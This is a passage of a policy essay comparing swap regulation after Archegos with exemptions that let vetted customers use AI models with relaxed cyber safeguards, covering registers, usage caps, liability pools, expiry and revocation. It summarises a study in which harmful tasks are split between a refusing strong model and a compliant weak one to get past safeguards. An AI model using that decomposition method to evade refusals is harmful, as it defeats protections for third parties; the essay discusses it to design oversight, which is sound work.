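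In the last week of March, the media company ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest holdings, announced a share sale, and its share price fell by about half in four days. Archegos couldn't meet its margin calls, and its banks lost more than $10 billion. Credit Suisse alone lost $5.5 billion on a client that had brought it less than $20 million in revenue the year before. Archegos's buying had also pushed up the prices that ordinary ViacomCBS shareholders paid. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, after hearing that Archegos had lied to its banks about its holdings.

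Much of the new regime was not yet in force when Archegos fell. Reporting of swaps on single shares began on 8 November 2021, seven months later and more than eleven years after Dodd-Frank. Regulators were still phasing in initial margin, starting with the largest firms, and had not reached Archegos. I doubt that reporting alone would have protected the banks, because they can't see one another's entries in a repository. With reporting, the SEC could have seen the whole position if someone there had looked for it.

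In December 2021 the SEC proposed a more direct remedy. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* explains that firms would have had to report large positions in these swaps, which would then have been made public. Opponents said that publication would let rivals trade against an investor who was still building a stake. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, and Mondaq's *SEC Withdraws Several Gensler-Era Rule Proposals Impacting Investment Managers* notes that the agency would have to start the rulemaking process again to adopt such a rule.

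### Loosening since 2025

On 19 December 2025, CFTC staff let energy dealers leave some swaps out of the total that requires them to register once it passes $8 billion. The swaps must be with a non-financial business that produces, processes, trades or uses the commodity and is hedging that business. Cadwalader's *CFTC Energy End-User Swaps Pilot Program Reflects Renewed Reassessment* (2026) reports that electric companies had asked for the change because energy prices distort the total. They have a point, since a dealer whose swaps cover 2 billion units of gas has $6 billion of notional amount at $3 a unit and $10 billion at $5, even though its business is the same. But customers are also most likely to default when prices swing wildly.

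The CFTC said the pilot could save consumers "potentially billions of dollars", in an announcement reprinted by Mondo Visione. Dealers must give notice, keep records and send monthly reports so that staff can test this claim. But they report for only three months, while FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Relief for Energy Commodity End-User Swaps from Dealer Threshold* notes that the relief lasts until the agency replaces it with a rule or guidance. The pilot also weakens the assumption behind the end-user exception, since more manufacturers may now hedge with a dealer that has no duty to register.

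The same day, staff excused managers of some private funds from registering, as long as they sell only to "qualified eligible persons", according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Relief from CPO/CTA Registration* (2026). Katten's *CFTC No-Action Reinstates Broad Registration Exemption for Institutional CPOs* notes that this largely restores an exemption the CFTC rescinded in 2012.

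In July 2026 the CFTC ended routine reports of large positions in physical commodity swaps. It can still demand records from a particular trader, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026). The trade associations ISDA, FIA and SIFMA (2026) had argued that the reports were always a stopgap until repositories worked. That reasoning is fair if the repositories are reliable, but the CFTC and the SEC had published doubts about their reliability less than a month before the reports ended.

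### Who outside the sale sees the records

Nobody seems to have proposed applying the full set of swap rules to AI. The conditions suggested below are inferences, though AI laws, programmes and proposals already contain parts of them.

When a bank uses a model under zero retention or with customer-held logs, no one but the buyer and seller routinely learns anything about that use. State laws require some reports. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants a duty to promptly report incidents involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds these up. But these duties begin only after someone has recognised an incident.

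A register of exemptions would begin earlier. For each exempt organisation, a public agency could record its name, which safeguards have been relaxed, the number of users, how records are kept, and a monthly count of serious alerts by category. The agency would not need to see any prompts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already separates an alert's category and severity from its content.

Archegos is the reason to have one register for all suppliers. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split harmful tasks between a strong model that refuses bad requests and a weak one that doesn't. The strong model did the difficult parts that looked innocent. When the task was writing insecure code, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than 3% of the time. A customer approved by two AI companies could divide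 its work in the same way, so that each company saw only part of it.

Attackers would badly want a register of everyone who holds a permissive cyber model, so it would need strong protection. Many businesses would also dislike the government knowing how they use AI. The history of swap reporting suggests keeping the form short, because five facts that an agency checks are more useful than 128 that it can't rely on. Even a short form would be useless if the agency had no staff to read it.

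### Limits that no status can waive

The rules against fraud and manipulation now apply to every swap trader, however wealthy. The closest equivalent in AI is each company's own list of banned uses, which the company can change at any time.

Under Amodei's firmer proposal, an outside body would test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this to aircraft certification. The customer's status wouldn't matter as long as the law treated a restricted release as a release. SB 53 does, because it generally counts giving a model to any third party for use as deployment. A law that covered only generally available models would miss Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

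Testing a model before release leaves open what an approved customer may do with it. The incidents of July 2026 suggest two limits that should apply to every customer doing offensive security work. A control separate from the model should stop it from reaching systems outside the agreed test, and a person who can shut it down should be on call while it runs. Both limits protect third parties from an honest customer's mistakes, so neither should be waived because the customer is skilled.

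These limits would hinder some legitimate work. An independent researcher couldn't simply leave a model running overnight. Investigators who trace criminals sometimes need to examine a server whose owner will never agree. Microsoft gets court orders before it seizes the infrastructure of criminal networks, and investigators could do something similar, though it would be slow.

Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written too early can miss the real risks. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Amodei's company, Anthropic, of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would suit it and hold back smaller rivals. He was talking about earlier and milder laws, but the objection applies with more force to compulsory testing, which a new company would find harder to afford. This is a reason to let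 someone other than the largest developers write the tests, but it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary.

### How large an exempt use may grow

The end-user exception naturally limits the size of a hedge, since a $10 million loan supports a hedge of at most $10 million. Dealers face a numerical limit, the $8 billion threshold, which includes dealing by affiliates under common control so that a firm can't avoid it by splitting up.

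Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users are the closest equivalent in AI. They work well against stolen logins, but they measure an exempt customer's power about as badly as notional amount measures risk. If each of 25 users runs 40 copies of a model, the customer has 1,000 automated testers. A better limit would tie exempt use to the systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, just as a hedge is tied to a risk that the company has. A hospital with 3,000 machines would get enough capacity to test 3,000 machines, and it would have to explain a sudden request for ten times as much.

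Growth could also bring new duties instead of a ban. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms take on extra obligations once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI company could take on similar duties once its exempt customers together pass some number, including a duty to show what would happen if they all misused or lost the model at once. That duty would be needed to catch the problem of the ten banks, each of which looked safe by itself.

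Thresholds distort behaviour, though. Cadwalader describes energy firms that limited their dealing to stay under $8 billion, which left their customers with fewer firms to hedge with. A security firm near its cap might likewise turn away a small client who needed help. Any threshold chosen now would also be a guess, because nobody has published good data on how much harm a given amount of exempt use causes.

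### Who pays for harm to strangers

Margin pays the other party to a swap, and third parties who are harmed have no claim on it. An AI exemption therefore needs a way to compensate them, which derivatives law never supplied. The RISE Act would instead stop them from suing one possible defendant, the AI developer.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that developers should have to pay for some harms even if they were careful, and should be required to carry insurance. The United States has a version of this for nuclear power. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute. In return, the law caps their total liability, so the public bears any costs above the cap.

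Insurers may not want to cover AI, because they price risks from past claims and there are few so far. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary company policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Compulsory cover could also shut out careful users who can't afford it. A bank could easily pay for a policy costing $50,000 a year, but the expense might put a two-person testing firm with a perfect record out of business.

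It would be simpler to start with what the pump-maker already explains in its annual filing, which is how it will meet its obligations if the swap goes badly. An organisation applying for relaxed cyber safeguards could likewise explain how it would pay the owner of a network that its model damaged by mistake. A small firm without a good answer could join a pool. If 9,700 accounts each paid $1,000 a year, the pool would collect $9.7 million, enough to cover many repairs and lost working days but far too little for a catastrophe.

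### When the exemption lapses

Congress put no end date on the swap exclusions of 2000, but some newer exemptions have one. Since August 2026, dealers have been able to trade with certain newly started funds without exchanging initial margin, but only for up to three years, according to the law firm Chapman. Daily gains and losses still have to be covered.

Temporary relief can be extended past its end date. In 2019 the SEC said it would not enforce parts of its swap reporting rules for a limited period, which was due to end in November 2025. By the time the SEC extended it to November 2029, every firm in the market had come to rely on it. The energy pilot has the opposite problem, because its relief has no end date but the reporting that goes with it does. An agency can make a real decision about renewal only if it still has fresh data when the end date arrives.

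The best work on expiry in AI concerns outsiders who test models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that access end on a set date, and lists "Access Persistence" among seven security risks. The project, which Google supported, did not study paying customers. But a forgotten login is just as dangerous at a bank as at a testing laboratory, so the recommendation easily applies to paying customers too.

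An exemption for AI probably needs to lapse for other reasons as well. A year is a long time when new models can arrive every few weeks, and approval to use one model is weak evidence that the same customer should have a much stronger one. OpenAI already leaves its newest general model out of some existing approvals. A review should also follow if the customer is taken over or the person responsible for the work leaves. Frequent renewal takes time and favours firms with compliance departments. It could also cut off a hospital in the middle of an attack, so an expired approval for defensive work should continue briefly while someone reviews it.

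### Taking access back

AI companies can withdraw access at once, which gives them a large advantage over swap regulators. If a bank decides in the second year of a five-year swap that the pump-maker should never have had it, the contract still binds both of them until it ends. When Congress faced the same difficulty in 2010, it exempted existing swaps from clearing as long as firms reported them, and some thirty-year contracts from that time won't end until the late 2030s. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer as soon as the government's order arrived.

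An AI company can therefore take the risk of admitting some customers it isn't sure about, which a swap dealer can't. But it has to notice misuse first, and plain zero retention makes that much harder. Fast withdrawal also hurts customers who have come to depend on a model, and a company that cuts off an honest customer by mistake should have to hear an appeal quickly.

The advantage disappears once outsiders have copies of the model itself. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model) to researchers who applied and passed a check. Within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could still refuse new applicants, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

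What a model produces can escape in the same way. If a customer saves a working exploit and then loses access to the model, the exploit still works against any unpatched computer. The power to withdraw access is therefore a better reason for leniency with some tasks than with others. When a model monitors a hospital's network for intruders, the danger more or less ends once the company switches the model off. But a model that writes exploits or designs proteins leaves files behind, so for that work the checks have to come before the customer gets access.
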